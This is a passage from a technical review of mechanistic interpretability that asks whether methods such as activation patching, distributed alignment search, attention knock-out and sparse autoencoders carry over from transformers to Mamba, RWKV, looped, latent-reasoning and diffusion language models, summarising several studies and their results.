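In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a criterion for testing whether two networks use the same algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. Their procedure estimates whether two models share an interpretation without requiring anyone to specify it. This could be useful for a new architecture, for which researchers may have no candidate algorithm, but so far Sun and Toneva have tried the procedure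 only on transformer-based models.

Running on many architectures is poor evidence for a method by itself, since probes do so too and have a known weakness. Finding the same intermediate variables in networks of different architectures that solve the same task would be much more convincing. John proposes looking for such convergence by training several architectures on several real-world datasets and working out what each network represents and how. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, initial results suggest that several findings about transformers reflect more general properties of neural networks. The review describes separating these from architecture-specific findings as a promising research direction.

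If the method found different variables in two networks, the result would be harder to interpret, because the method might have failed or the networks might really use different algorithms. One reason to expect different algorithms at least some of the time is that training improves a network in small steps, so it favours algorithms that it can assemble gradually. Another commenter on *The Plan*, who had not worked out the mathematics in detail, imagines a solution with 1,000 parts. If none of the parts helps until all are in place, the training time is exponential in 1,000. If the network can learn them in useful chunks of at most 50, the time is exponential only in 50. If the architecture affects which chunks are useful on their own, networks with different architectures could learn different algorithms from the same data.

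### Understanding the first fluent model

Other researchers consider architecture-independence nice to have but not an important criterion for choosing a method. They think the hardest step is understanding a first AI that uses language fluently, even one as old as GPT-2. Nobody knows how to write a conventional program that speaks English, let alone one that reasons, so researchers don't know in advance what kind of mechanism to expect. They compare this to studying alien minds, where the first would be extremely difficult to understand but the second would be much easier, because researchers would already have seen one way for such a mind to work.

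On this view, it makes sense to use every available shortcut on the first model. A tool that relies on attention heads might succeed on a transformer where a more general tool would fail. Once researchers had explained the first model, they could look for similar mechanisms in other architectures, even if they had to build new tools.

The argument depends on the first model being sufficiently like the later ones. Researchers studied image classifiers in detail before they turned to language models, and that experience did not make language models easy to understand. Proponents can answer that image classifiers are much less capable, so they aren't comparable. Very small language models may not be comparable either. Some models trained on simple children's stories produce sensible text with only 64 numbers in each activation, but they may rely largely on which tokens tend to follow which,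 so explaining them might reveal little about how larger models reason.

Critics can make the same point about current language models. If the systems that matter most in the future are not language models, a full explanation of today's models would explain qualitatively weaker systems. These critics still expect some of the knowledge to transfer. They would like researchers to estimate how well each kind of work transfers, which seems more useful than sorting methods into general and specific ones.

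Another argument for specialised methods is that safety may not require researchers to understand every model, as long as they can interpret one model at each level of capability and make a convincing case for using it. For example, nobody needs to understand GPT-4 itself if researchers can interpret an equally capable model. Developers could then choose an architecture that suits the available methods, or design one for the purpose. Researchers already build some models to be interpretable, such as concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-defined concepts and then use only those to produce an answer.

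It could be hard to persuade developers to use an interpretable model, because they would have a reason to prefer a cheaper or more capable one that nobody understands. Researchers would also need a new interpretable model each time capabilities improved. Interpretability research would have to keep up with the most capable models, which is easier if its methods still work when the architecture changes.

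The comparison with alien minds relies on much the same assumption as the search for shared algorithms. Explaining one network should help with the next architecture if the hard part is discovering how a network can produce language at all, but researchers may have to repeat most of the work if the hard part is disentangling each network's particular implementation. Nobody can yet measure how much a complete explanation of one fluent model would help with a second, because no such explanation exists. But researchers can test a smaller version of the claim by explaining a single behaviour in a transformer and checking whether the explanation helps them find the mechanism in a recurrent model.

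### Relying only on inputs and outputs

Black-box methods work even on a system that has no activations, or none that a researcher can reach. For instance, to find out why an image classifier gives the answer "dog", a researcher can cover one part of the picture at a time and record how much the score for "dog" falls. The resulting saliency map shows which regions affect the answer. The procedure works just as well if the classifier isn't a neural network, and researchers can adapt it to text, tables or the environments in which AI agents act.

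Supporters of black-box methods value them as a safeguard in case a change of architecture makes all other methods obsolete. They suspect that methods that look inside a model would take real effort to adapt, even to a new neural network architecture trained by gradient descent.

Saliency maps have a mixed reputation, partly because some are little more informative than an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the classifier. This criticism applies to certain maps computed from gradients, which require access to the network's internals. Maps made by covering parts of the input don't have this weakness.

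A more serious objection is that black-box methods show only how a system responds to the inputs someone tries. Suppose a classifier recognises dolphins in the water by the blue background and dolphins elsewhere by their shape. A researcher who tests only one kind of picture will miss one of these cues. Someone who has found the part of the network that responds to blue backgrounds can check what else activates it. Activation patching also depends on the chosen inputs, so looking inside the network reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

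Black-box methods also cannot distinguish between algorithms whose outputs always match, such as the two equivalent versions of "(A and B) or C", no matter how many inputs are tested. This might not matter to someone who could test every possible input, because they would already know everything the network can do. But a language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, and knowing its internal algorithm can help predict what it does on the untested ones.

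Researchers also need interventions to check other interpretability methods. Jessica Rumbelow, an AI researcher, points out that for models of any reasonable size, there is no known right answer to compare a result with. A model may represent a concept in a strange, scattered way, so an accurate result can look like a failure. It is also easy to optimise a method until it gives results that look sensible but don't capture what the model is doing. Rumbelow therefore thinks good tests are typically causal, such as steering and patching. Both require more than black-box access.

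### Assuming something about the encoding

Researchers may have little to say about all AI systems at once, so a useful theory has to assume something about the systems it covers. Computer scientists can describe any deterministic AI system as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, but few useful statements are true of all Turing machines. No single procedure can even determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever stop.

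In causal abstraction, if unrestricted alignment maps can match any algorithm to any network, a perfect match under such maps is not evidence of which algorithm the network uses. Sutter and colleagues, who proved the theorem behind this argument, conclude that causal abstraction cannot explain a network without some assumption about how it encodes information.

A single theory can still cover many architectures. Researchers can assume that a network encodes variables in linear subspaces without assuming that it has attention heads, and distributed alignment search (DAS) would be meaningful wherever that assumption is true. But the assumption needs its own evidence, and success on transformers is only indirect evidence about a recurrent state. A researcher could therefore run the same procedure on both architectures and have good reason to believe only one of the results.

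### Where the views disagree

Supporters of black-box methods doubt that researchers will always have access to a model's internals. A company can usually inspect the models it trains, but an outsider who uses them through a public interface usually can't overwrite their activations. Access also depends on the architecture, because a researcher can intervene only on values that the software computes and makes available.

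The next disagreement is about what should transfer. Someone who mainly needs a working tool may find it encouraging that Sharma and colleagues could patch Mamba at all. Someone who expects different architectures to learn the same algorithms needs a transformer and a recurrent model to yield the same explanation of the same behaviour. The argument about the first alien mind sets an intermediate requirement, that having the first explanation makes the second much easier to find, even if the two differ.

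Even researchers who agree on the goal may disagree about which units to test. Attention heads are an obvious choice in a transformer. In a recurrent model, a researcher could intervene on single neurons, a learned subspace or the entire recurrent state, and these choices may lead to different explanations. Knowing the algorithm a transformer uses would suggest which variables to look for in the recurrent model, but not necessarily where to find them.

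The theorem about alignment maps raises the question of how much freedom a search should have. A search with too little freedom can miss a variable that the network encodes in an unexpected way, but one with too much can find variables that the network doesn't use. Nobody knows in advance how much freedom is right for an architecture that researchers have barely studied.

Researchers also differ on how far to trust a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Many consider causal evidence of this kind the best available, but DAS could steer even some untrained networks when their hidden layers were large enough. Researchers can compare a surprising result on a familiar transformer with years of earlier findings. They would have few such findings for a new architecture, so they would rely more on the score itself and on controls such as untrained networks and new inputs.

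## What the methods require of a network

Researchers can run such controls on a new architecture only if they can carry out the interventions. Activation patching works in principle on any computational graph, but researchers get that graph from a program, which may not expose every activation. The interventions also require corresponding sites in the base and source runs, and DAS requires gradients. These requirements are harder to meet when a network repeats its computation.

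### How software finds intervention points

Most researchers write neural networks in PyTorch, a Python library in which a network consists of modules. A module can be the whole model, one layer or a single matrix multiplication. PyTorch lets a user attach a function, called a hook, to any module. Whenever the module runs, the hook receives the module's input and output, and it can store the output or return a different one. Storing and replacing outputs is enough for activation patching.

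The intervention libraries pyvene and nnsight both let researchers refer to modules by name, and neither requires a transformer. In pyvene, the researcher lists the components and positions to change, and an intervention can have trainable parameters, such as the rotation in DAS. In nnsight, the researcher writes ordinary code that reads and overwrites values during a run. The model can run on a remote server if it is too large for the researcher's machine. TransformerLens began as a library for GPT-style transformers. It gives the same names to the same sites in many models, which makes experiments easy to repeat, but someone has to map a new architecture onto those names first.

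A module hook can reach only the inputs and outputs of modules. In the Llama models, for example, each MLP multiplies two vectors element by element and then applies a matrix to the product. The editing method ROME needs that product, and a hook can read it only because the programmers happened to make the matrix multiplication a module, which takes the product as its input. If they had written both steps as plain code, the network would compute the same function, but a hook could not read the product.

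In the code example in graphpatch's *What is activation patching?*, the researcher gives the library a PyTorch model and an example input, and PyTorch's tracing tools record the model's operations as nodes of a graph. The researcher can then patch any node, even one without its own module. Recent versions of nnsight can also reach individual operations inside a module's code.

Tracing works best when a program performs the same operations on every input. If the program chooses between two calculations based on a value it has computed, a trace from one example contains only the calculation that example triggered. A tracer also cannot record the individual operations inside a precompiled program that runs on the graphics processor, so it records that program as a single node.

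### Values that the software never exposes

Fast networks rely on precompiled programs of this kind, called kernels. A fused kernel runs several operations in a row and keeps the intermediate results in the processor's small, fast memory, because moving them to main memory and back would often take longer than the arithmetic. These intermediate results are lost when the kernel finishes. Transformers have this problem too, since the usual fast attention kernels never store the full table of attention weights.

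Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) had to adapt their software twice for *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*. They trained small models of seven architectures to look up values in a list (after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3). First, they modified the code that all the models shared so that pyvene could intervene on the inputs and outputs of layers and their main components. To intervene inside Mamba's layers, they then loaded the trained weights into a plain PyTorch implementation and confirmed that the model performed as before. The results from these extra sites changed their explanation of how Mamba solves the task.

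Reimplementing a network requires its weights, the architecture's exact equations and enough computing power to run a slower program. Arora and colleagues had all three because they had trained the models themselves. Reimplementation could be most of the work for a large model with kernels that only its developers understand or that an AI system wrote.

An architecture can have more than one computational graph. For example, a program can update a recurrent state one token at a time, or it can combine blocks of tokens in parallel and reach the same result sooner. Some of the intermediate values in the parallel version are not the state at any token, so the two programs offer different sites for intervention. Because their outputs match, comparing outputs can't show which graph a researcher should try to explain.

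### Corresponding sites and gradients

If two prompts have the same number of tokens and differ in one word, layer 5 at the third token of one corresponds to layer 5 at the third token of the other. If the prompts differ in a name that takes two tokens in one and four in the other, the researcher has to choose a correspondence, such as matching the last token of each name.

The choice is harder when the input determines which parts of the network run. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many MLPs. An MLP that processed the token in the source run may not run on the base input, so it has no activation to overwrite. The researcher could force the model to use it, but that changes the routing decision as well as the activation.

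Whole-state patching needs only forward runs, but DAS must calculate how a small change to the patched activation would affect the output. Every operation between the site and the output therefore has to support gradients. Kernels written only for generating text may not support them, and the failure doesn't always produce an error. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes an example from Huginn, a language model that applies the same four layers many times. Huginn runs some repetitions with gradients switched off. If the user specifies the number of repetitions in the obvious way, gradients are off for all of them, and every gradient through the loop is exactly zero, with no error message.

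### Unrolling a loop

Huginn is a looped transformer, which reuses its layers to compute for longer without needing more weights. Ouro-2.6B, another example, passes text through its full stack of 48 layers four times. As with a recurrent network, the researcher has to unroll the cycle first, here by treating each use of a layer as a separate node. Wang and Reid number Ouro's nodes as

node = 48 × pass + layer

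with both counts starting at 0, so layer 10 in the second pass is node 58. Ouro has 192 such nodes. Huginn has 68 if its four layers run 16 times, because two more layers come before the loop and two after it. For a 20-token prompt, Ouro offers 3,840 combinations of node and position, compared with 960 for a single pass.

Ordinary hooks do not distinguish between passes through the same layer. A hook that records a layer's output overwrites its record on every pass, so only the last output survives. Wang and Reid wrote an adapter that counts the passes and acts only on the chosen one. They also had to hold the random numbers constant in Huginn, which otherwise starts each run from a new random state, so that the base and source runs would differ only in their prompts.

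Activations from the same pass of a looped model may still come from different stages of the computation. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) shows that Huginn's activations stop changing after a different number of passes at different tokens, and that later tokens sometimes settle before earlier ones. Once an activation has settled, the exact pass matters little. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that three of four looped models, including Huginn, quickly approach a fixed point, while the fourth, Ouro, keeps drifting.

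### When later passes undo a patch

Wang and Reid tested the effect of intervening in one pass of Ouro, using 192 trials in which the answer depended on an intermediate concept, such as a country. For each concept, they had estimated a direction in the activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce the corresponding word. They moved the activation's component from one concept's direction to another's and checked whether the answer changed to match.

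| Passes in which they swapped the concept | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |

The same experiment succeeded in 42% of trials on Qwen3.6-27B, a transformer without loops, so the sustained swap worked about as well in Ouro as the ordinary swap did in Qwen.

The low scores for single passes have different causes depending on the pass. When a swap in pass 2 failed, the new answer typically rose to 7th place among the model's predictions by the end of that pass. By the end of pass 4, it had fallen to 44th and the original answer was back in first place, apparently because the later passes recomputed the original concept from the prompt. No later pass could undo a swap in pass 4, but the original answer was already so well established by then that failed swaps typically raised the new one only to 11th.

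A patch with no effect is therefore hard to interpret in a looped model. When Wang and Reid removed one concept's direction in pass 2 of Ouro, all 42 previously correct answers stayed the same. When they removed ten directions in the same pass, only 6 of the 42 stayed correct. Removing ten directions for random words, even in all three later passes, left 37 correct. Ouro could evidently repair the narrow change but not the wide one, so the first result does not show that the model had no need for the concept in pass 2.

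In Huginn, the prompt can overwrite a patch to the model's state, because the model combines its current state with an encoding of the prompt on every pass. Wang and Reid replaced this encoding with one from a prompt that differed by one word, and left the state alone. The output switched to the other prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, including those in which the replacement began at pass 12 of 16. If a researcher patches only the state, the original prompt's encoding still enters the computation on every remaining pass.

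Apart from the replaced encoding, these interventions change only selected directions. *Beyond the Training Horizon* reports whole-state patches in a much smaller looped model with three layers, trained to follow up to 11 links in a graph of entities. The test used 64 chains of 14 links, and the source input had the same links but began at a different entity. With the activation at the fifth link replaced on every pass from the third to the last, the model gave the answer for the source's starting entity in 73.4% of cases and its original answer in 12.5%. In this model, a position cannot receive information from later ones, so the patched activation contained nothing about the last nine links. The model must have applied them itself, which makes this stronger evidence of step-by-step computation than a patch that could carry the final answer.

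Which pass an activation comes from also matters. In the same model, the researchers copied an entity's representation to a later position either when it was fresh or after five more passes. The correct entity could still be read from the older copy 96.9% of the time, but the model's highest average probability for the correct next entity fell from 0.650 with the fresh copy to 0.038 with the older one. So two activations can encode the same entity without being interchangeable.

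### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some language models do part of their reasoning without producing words. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compares two such designs, COCONUT and CODI, which feed a hidden vector back into the model as its next input for several steps before answering. These models are easy to unroll because each latent step becomes an extra position in the sequence.

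In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model with six latent steps on short calculations. Given x1, x2 and x3, the model had to compute s = x1·x2 + 1 and then s·x3 + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For inputs 7, 8 and 3, s is 57, which leaves 7, so the answer is 7·3 + 1 = 22. Liang and Pan changed x2, which made the answer wrong, and then restored activations from the correct run at one position at a time.

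Restoring the position just before the latent steps recovered up to 100% of the accuracy. Restoring the first latent step recovered about 80% and the second about 70% at some layers, but restoring later steps recovered nothing. When Liang and Pan changed x3 instead, restoring any one of the latent steps didn't help, but restoring the answer position did. They conclude that the latent steps supply s and that x3 reaches the answer by a more direct route.

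Liang and Pan could read s from all six steps, so the zeros at the later steps do not show that s is absent there. The zeros may occur because the answer position can attend to every latent step, and a correction at one late step leaves the wrong value in the earlier ones. This resembles the backup heads in GPT-2 small, except that the copies of the value are spread across steps instead of components.

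A network can be easy to unroll even if its unrolled steps do no reasoning. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) ran steering experiments on COCONUT and concluded that its latent steps are mostly placeholders.

### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts from a sequence of blanks and fills them in over several steps. At each step, it predicts all the missing tokens at once and keeps some of the predictions. *TraceQuery* (2026) points out that, unlike in ordinary generation, a step number therefore doesn't correspond to a position in the text. By the same step, the base and source runs may have filled in different words in different places.

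A graph of the whole process needs a copy of the network for every step. LLaDA-8B has 32 layers, so eight steps give 256 combinations of layer and step. Committing to a token is also an all-or-nothing choice, which a small change in an activation usually doesn't alter. DAS therefore cannot use ordinary gradients to account for how a patch would affect later steps through the tokens the model commits to.

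*TimeROME-DLM* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2026) patched LLaDA-8B during generation. It added noise to the subject of a factual question, restored the original activations at one layer and one step, and let the model generate all later tokens freely. The measured effect therefore includes any change in those later tokens. The effect, averaged over only eight facts, was largest in layers 8 to 19 at the second and third of the eight steps.

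Yao and colleagues then tried to suppress 40 facts by adding a correction to the activations at layer 19. The correction lowered the log-probability of the answers by 83 nats (units of the natural logarithm) when applied at every step, and by 32 when applied at one early step. They explain that the answer may be determined at any step, so a correction at one step often misses it. But correcting every step also lowered the log-probability of facts that the model was supposed to keep by about 54 nats, so much of the effect was general damage.

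*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) avoids the problem of diverging runs by studying a single step. It compares LLaDA-8B's predictions for a sentence with the answer masked and for the same sentence with the subject masked too. The model is trained on masked text, so this corruption is more natural than noise. Restoring the subject's activations in the first nine layers recovered about 94% of the lost probability. The result is easier to interpret than that of a patch during generation, but it does not show how a change at one step would affect the next.

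The two approaches also locate facts in different places. Yao and colleagues report that diffusion models lack the early MLP site found in ordinary transformers. Guo and colleagues found that early MLPs are mainly responsible for recalling facts, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an early MLP site in all four models it examined, including the diffusion model Dream and the ordinary transformer Qwen. The studies used different facts and corruptions, so their results may not differ only because some examined one step and others a whole generation.

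Patching between different generation steps would add another complication. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) trained probes that could predict, from the activations of LLaDA and Dream, how far generation had progressed. An activation patched from step 6 into step 2 could therefore carry information about the wrong step as well as the intended fact.

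## Tests on state space and recurrent models

Recurrent language models meet most of these requirements. They have layers and token positions, they support gradients, and anyone can download the weights of several capable ones. Researchers have therefore used them to test whether methods developed on transformers also work on recurrent models and produce the same findings.

Sharma and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They ran the same experiments on Mamba-2.8b, the largest Mamba model at the time, and on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size.

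### Inside a Mamba layer

A transformer layer has an attention step and an MLP. A Mamba layer combines their roles in one block, which does the following for each token:

1. A matrix W_a transforms the residual stream into a vector a.
2. A convolution mixes a with the corresponding vectors of the three previous tokens, and a non-linear function turns the mixture into a vector c.
3. The state space module uses c to update the recurrent state, then reads a vector s from it.
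4. On a separate path, a matrix W_g and a non-linear function turn the residual stream into a gate, g.
5. The layer multiplies s and g element by element, applies a matrix W_o, and adds the result, o, to the residual stream.

Steps 2 and 3 move information between tokens, as attention does. The other steps process each token separately.

### Where Mamba recalls facts

Sharma and colleagues first patched the residual stream at every layer and position, using 400 facts from six relations, such as athletes' sports and companies' headquarters. Patching had strong effects at an early site, the last token of the subject ("Jordan" in "Michael Jordan professionally played") in the early to middle layers, and at a late site, the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in GPT models. In Mamba the transition between the sites is abrupt. The subject's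 last token matters up to about layer 46, after which the effect at the prompt's last token jumps to about 1.

The similarity is weaker inside the layers. In Pythia, the MLP outputs matter at the early site but not at the late one, which fits the idea that MLPs recall facts and attention then carries them to the end of the prompt. Sharma and colleagues found no Mamba component that acts only at the early site. The state space output s matters only at the late site, much like attention, while the layer output o matters at both. The gate g matters more at the early site, but its effect is very weak.

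To see which components contribute to recall, they restored the residual stream at the subject's last token while holding one component at its values from the base run, so that the restored information couldn't pass through that component. In the first 27 or so layers, holding o reduced the effect of restoration most, followed by g and then s. The large effect of o is unsurprising because s and g reach the residual stream only through it. The effects of g and s are more informative because they show that both of those paths matter.

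Sharma and colleagues also subtracted the separate effects of s and g from the effect of o, and attributed the large remainder at the early site to W_o. But the layer multiplies s by g, so the effect of restoring both can be larger than the sum of their separate effects. The remainder could come from this interaction.

### Editing facts and approximating relations

If a patch finds where a model recalls a fact, an edit near that site might change the fact. The editing method ROME normally changes a matrix in an MLP, but Mamba has no MLPs, so Sharma and colleagues tried editing W_a, W_g and W_o in turn at each layer. They tested the edits with 2,000 false facts, such as Emmanuel Macron being the president of England. A good edit makes the false answer more likely than the true one, still works when the prompt is reworded, and leaves facts about similar subjects unchanged (Joe Biden should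 still be president of the United States).

Editing any of the three matrices worked well across a range of early to middle layers, and editing W_o gave the best results overall. Edits to W_a in early layers often failed on reworded prompts, and edits to W_g became unreliable at some middle layers. Because edits to all three matrices could succeed, the results don't show which component stores the facts.

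A third experiment concerned how the model gets from a subject to an answer. For some relations in transformers, a simple formula can replace this part of the computation:

F(s) ≈ βJs + b

Here s is the subject's activation (not the state space output), J is a matrix of derivatives averaged over five examples, b is an offset and β is a scaling factor. The formula gave the correct answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. In both models it did badly on relations with many possible answers. The models are about equally linear by this measure, though they may encode individual relations differently.

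### Blocking information between two tokens

Attention knock-out was the hardest method to transfer. In a transformer's attention head, a researcher can cut the connection from token k to a later token q by setting a single attention score to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weight zero. Sharma and colleagues tried to construct an equivalent for Mamba:

1. The state space module combines its inputs linearly, so the direct contribution of the vector c at token k to the output at token q has an exact formula, C_q(A_{k+1}···A_q)B_k c_k. B_k writes the vector into the state, each A controls how much of it survives one more token, and C_q reads it out. A researcher can subtract this contribution.
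2. Information about token k also reaches q by other routes. The convolution spans four tokens, so the vectors c at the next three tokens contain some of it too.
3. Removing those traces would require dividing each of the three vectors into the shares of the tokens it mixes. The non-linear function after the convolution prevents an exact division. If token k contributes 1 and its neighbour −1, the function returns 0, but it returns 0.73 for 1 alone and −0.27 for −1 alone.

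When they subtracted only the direct contribution, Mamba could often still use information about token k. They therefore replaced the vector a at token k with its average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. This coarser intervention blocks specific information about k from reaching any later token through that layer.

The experiment covered 700 facts and blocked tokens in ten layers at a time. Blocking the tokens outside the subject in early to middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject's tokens had the largest effect in the early layers, where the model has to combine the pieces of a name, and in layers 43 to 48, where it seems to pass information about the subject to later tokens. This broadly matches the flow of information in GPT models.

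Sharma and colleagues make no strong claim about the final token's role in Mamba because their method is coarser than the one used on GPT models. The GPT studies blocked only connections into the final token, which isolated what that token itself reads from the subject. In Mamba, the intervention also changes every token between the subject and the final token, so a drop in probability could mean that the final token reads the subject directly or that an intermediate token does so first.

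Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, dispute that the finer intervention is impractical. They write Mamba's state space computation as a table of influences between tokens, similar to an attention table, and set individual entries to zero. For the original Mamba, this amounts to the subtraction that Sharma and colleagues tried first. Endy's team blocked connections into the last token in nine layers at a time, using 672 facts that all the compared models got right.

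| Blocked source | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Large drop in later middle layers | Large drop in later middle layers | Large drop in later middle layers |
| Relation (such as "is owned by") | Large drop in early layers | Drop, then rise, in late layers | Drop, then rise, in late layers |
| First token | Clear effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Last token itself | Little effect | Drop, then sharp rise, in late layers | Little effect |

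The first row is good evidence of a shared pattern, but the other rows show that the pattern doesn't extend to the whole computation, which differs even between the two versions of Mamba.

Blocking all of a subject's tokens together reduces the leak through the convolution but does not remove it, because the tokens just after the subject still contain traces of the subject. So although a large drop shows that the blocked connection matters, a small drop cannot show that no information gets through. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain the role of the convolution or the gate.

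Knock-out results need careful interpretation. When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. They do not explain this increase. The blocked information may normally lower the model's confidence, or the intervention may put the model in a state that ordinary inputs never produce.

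They also tried an intervention that has no direct equivalent in a standard transformer. Each channel of Mamba's state decays at its own rate. A channel that keeps 90% of its content at each step still has 35% after ten steps, while one that keeps 30% has almost none. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third of the channels between the subject and the last token had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them. Blocking the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect.

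### Does reading from left to right cause the early site?

Sharma and colleagues conjecture that models recall facts at the subject's last token because of the task rather than the architecture. A model that reads from left to right cannot recognise "Michael Jordan" until it reaches "Jordan", and facts about him are useful from that point on. If they are right, future left-to-right models should recall facts at a similar position, and researchers would know where to start looking in an unfamiliar architecture.

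Masked diffusion models can use the text on both sides of a token, but *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that their early site is also at the subject's last token. LLaDA is the more informative case because it was trained from scratch, while Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right transformer, and may have inherited the site.

LLaDA's result suggests that a model can develop the early site without learning to predict text from left to right. Left-to-right prediction could still be one of several causes, so the result doesn't refute the conjecture. LLaDA is a transformer, so its architecture might produce the site, but that would not explain the site in Mamba. The effect was also weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence. Left-to-right prediction may therefore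 make the effect stronger and more concentrated without being its source. These experiments corrupted the subject with noise, which Zhang and Nanda found can exaggerate such peaks.

The conjecture concerns when a model recalls a fact and gives little indication of which component recalls it. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that early MLPs had the largest effects in GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention had the largest effects in Qwen-based models. Their methods did not fully agree on the Qwen-based models, where restoring early attention had a large effect but severing it had little. The diffusion study found only a secondary role for early attention in a larger Qwen model. But if transformers can differ in this way, finding the familiar site in a new architecture will not identify the component responsible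 for recall.

The same intervention may not work in two models even if they recall a fact at the same site, because its success can also depend on how each model generates text. The diffusion study could edit facts with one-token answers in both kinds of model, but longer answers caused far more problems in the diffusion models. Changing a footballer's team to "Inter Miami", for example, requires two tokens. The editing method calculated the change with both tokens masked, but during generation the model fills in one token first and then predicts the other from a partly completed answer. Including such partial answers in the calculation restored much of the lost performance.

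### Following a name through Mamba

Finding a site is only a first step towards explaining a behaviour. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out the task. They used a harder version of the name-completion task from the GPT-2 studies, with three names instead of two. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac give away a necklace, and the model has to name the recipient, "Lucas". A 370-million-parameter Mamba model got about 96% of such prompts right.

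Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the input to each of the 48 layers and identified layers 0 and 39 as important. They then prevented all layers from moving task-relevant information between tokens, and restored this ability one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every minimal set of restored layers they found contained layers 15 and 39, but only 18% contained layer 0. Layer 0 is therefore important mainly for processing each token separately.

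In layer 39, information about each name entered the recurrent state one token after the name. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have moved it there. Separately patching the parts of the convolution that read the current and previous tokens showed that the part reading the immediately previous token had the strong effect, so layer 39's convolution makes the shift.

They used this knowledge to control the answer. For each name and position, they averaged the inputs to the state space module at the token after the name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the answer as intended more than 95% of the time. The averages for the first three names in the prompt were interchangeable with each other, but much less so with those for the two repeated names. Some earlier layer must therefore mark a name as a repetition.

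The explanation is partial. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found where the names enter the state and how to change them, and they found that layer 39 writes the relevant information only to the last token. They could not say what information earlier layers move between tokens or how later layers decode the answer, and they did not know why the model shifts names by one position.

### The same algorithm from different parts

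Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024, *Towards Universality*) found the same shift in a smaller Mamba model while studying induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, such as by predicting "B" after "A B … A". Transformers do this with two attention heads. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so B's position also records that A came before it. The second attends to that position and copies its token, B, as the prediction.

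Wang and colleagues traced Mamba's version backwards from the output, using inputs in which a different token replaced the first A or B:

1. Patching the recurrent state in layer 17 of 24 lowered B's logit by 8 to 10. The next most important layer, layer 20, lowered it by at most about 2.
2. Patching the inputs to that state had almost no effect at the position of B, but lowered the logit by at least 9 at the position after it.
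3. Patching the vectors that enter the convolution had a large effect at A when A differed between the inputs, and at B when B differed.

The convolution gathers A and B at the next position and writes them into the state together. When A appears again, the model uses it to retrieve B. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm, one using a convolution and a recurrent state where the other uses two attention heads.

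This is the best evidence here that an explanation can carry over between architectures along with the method. The researchers knew what to look for in Mamba because they knew the transformer's algorithm, although they had to find the components again. But induction is a very simple behaviour, and the comparison is qualitative. They did not write the algorithm as a causal model and measure its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in both networks.

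### Do the two architectures represent the same things?

In the same study, Wang and colleagues compared what Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M represent. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as a punctuation mark. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it across a million tokens.

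| What they compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of Pythia trained from a different random seed | 0.76 |
| Features from new autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

By this measure, changing the architecture matters only slightly more than changing the random seed. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity, so the result depends on comparing features instead of neurons. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature in layer l of Pythia's 12 layers typically matched one around layer 2l of Mamba's 24. Repeating the comparison with RWKV, another recurrent architecture, gave slightly lower correlations.

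The averages probably overstate how similar Mamba's features are to Pythia's. Mamba has twice as many layers as the second Pythia model, and so twice as many candidate features, which makes a close match easier to find. Most near-perfect matches were simple features that respond to a single token, while complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Later layers can also use two features differently even when both are active on the same words, and only an intervention could reveal this.

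### Steering, lenses and probes

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested methods meant to read or control a model without explaining its algorithm. To steer a model, they took the average difference between its activations on answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't, and added it to the residual stream. With the best layer chosen for each behaviour, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in a transformer trained on the same data. Sycophancy barely changed in either model.

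Researchers can also steer a recurrent model through its recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues added a vector to RWKV's state just before it began its response to "Tell me a story about dogs", and the model wrote the story in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, possibly because changes to the residual stream already alter the state.

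They also tested the tuned lens, a method that depends on the residual stream and learns to convert the activation at each layer into a prediction of the next token. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth.

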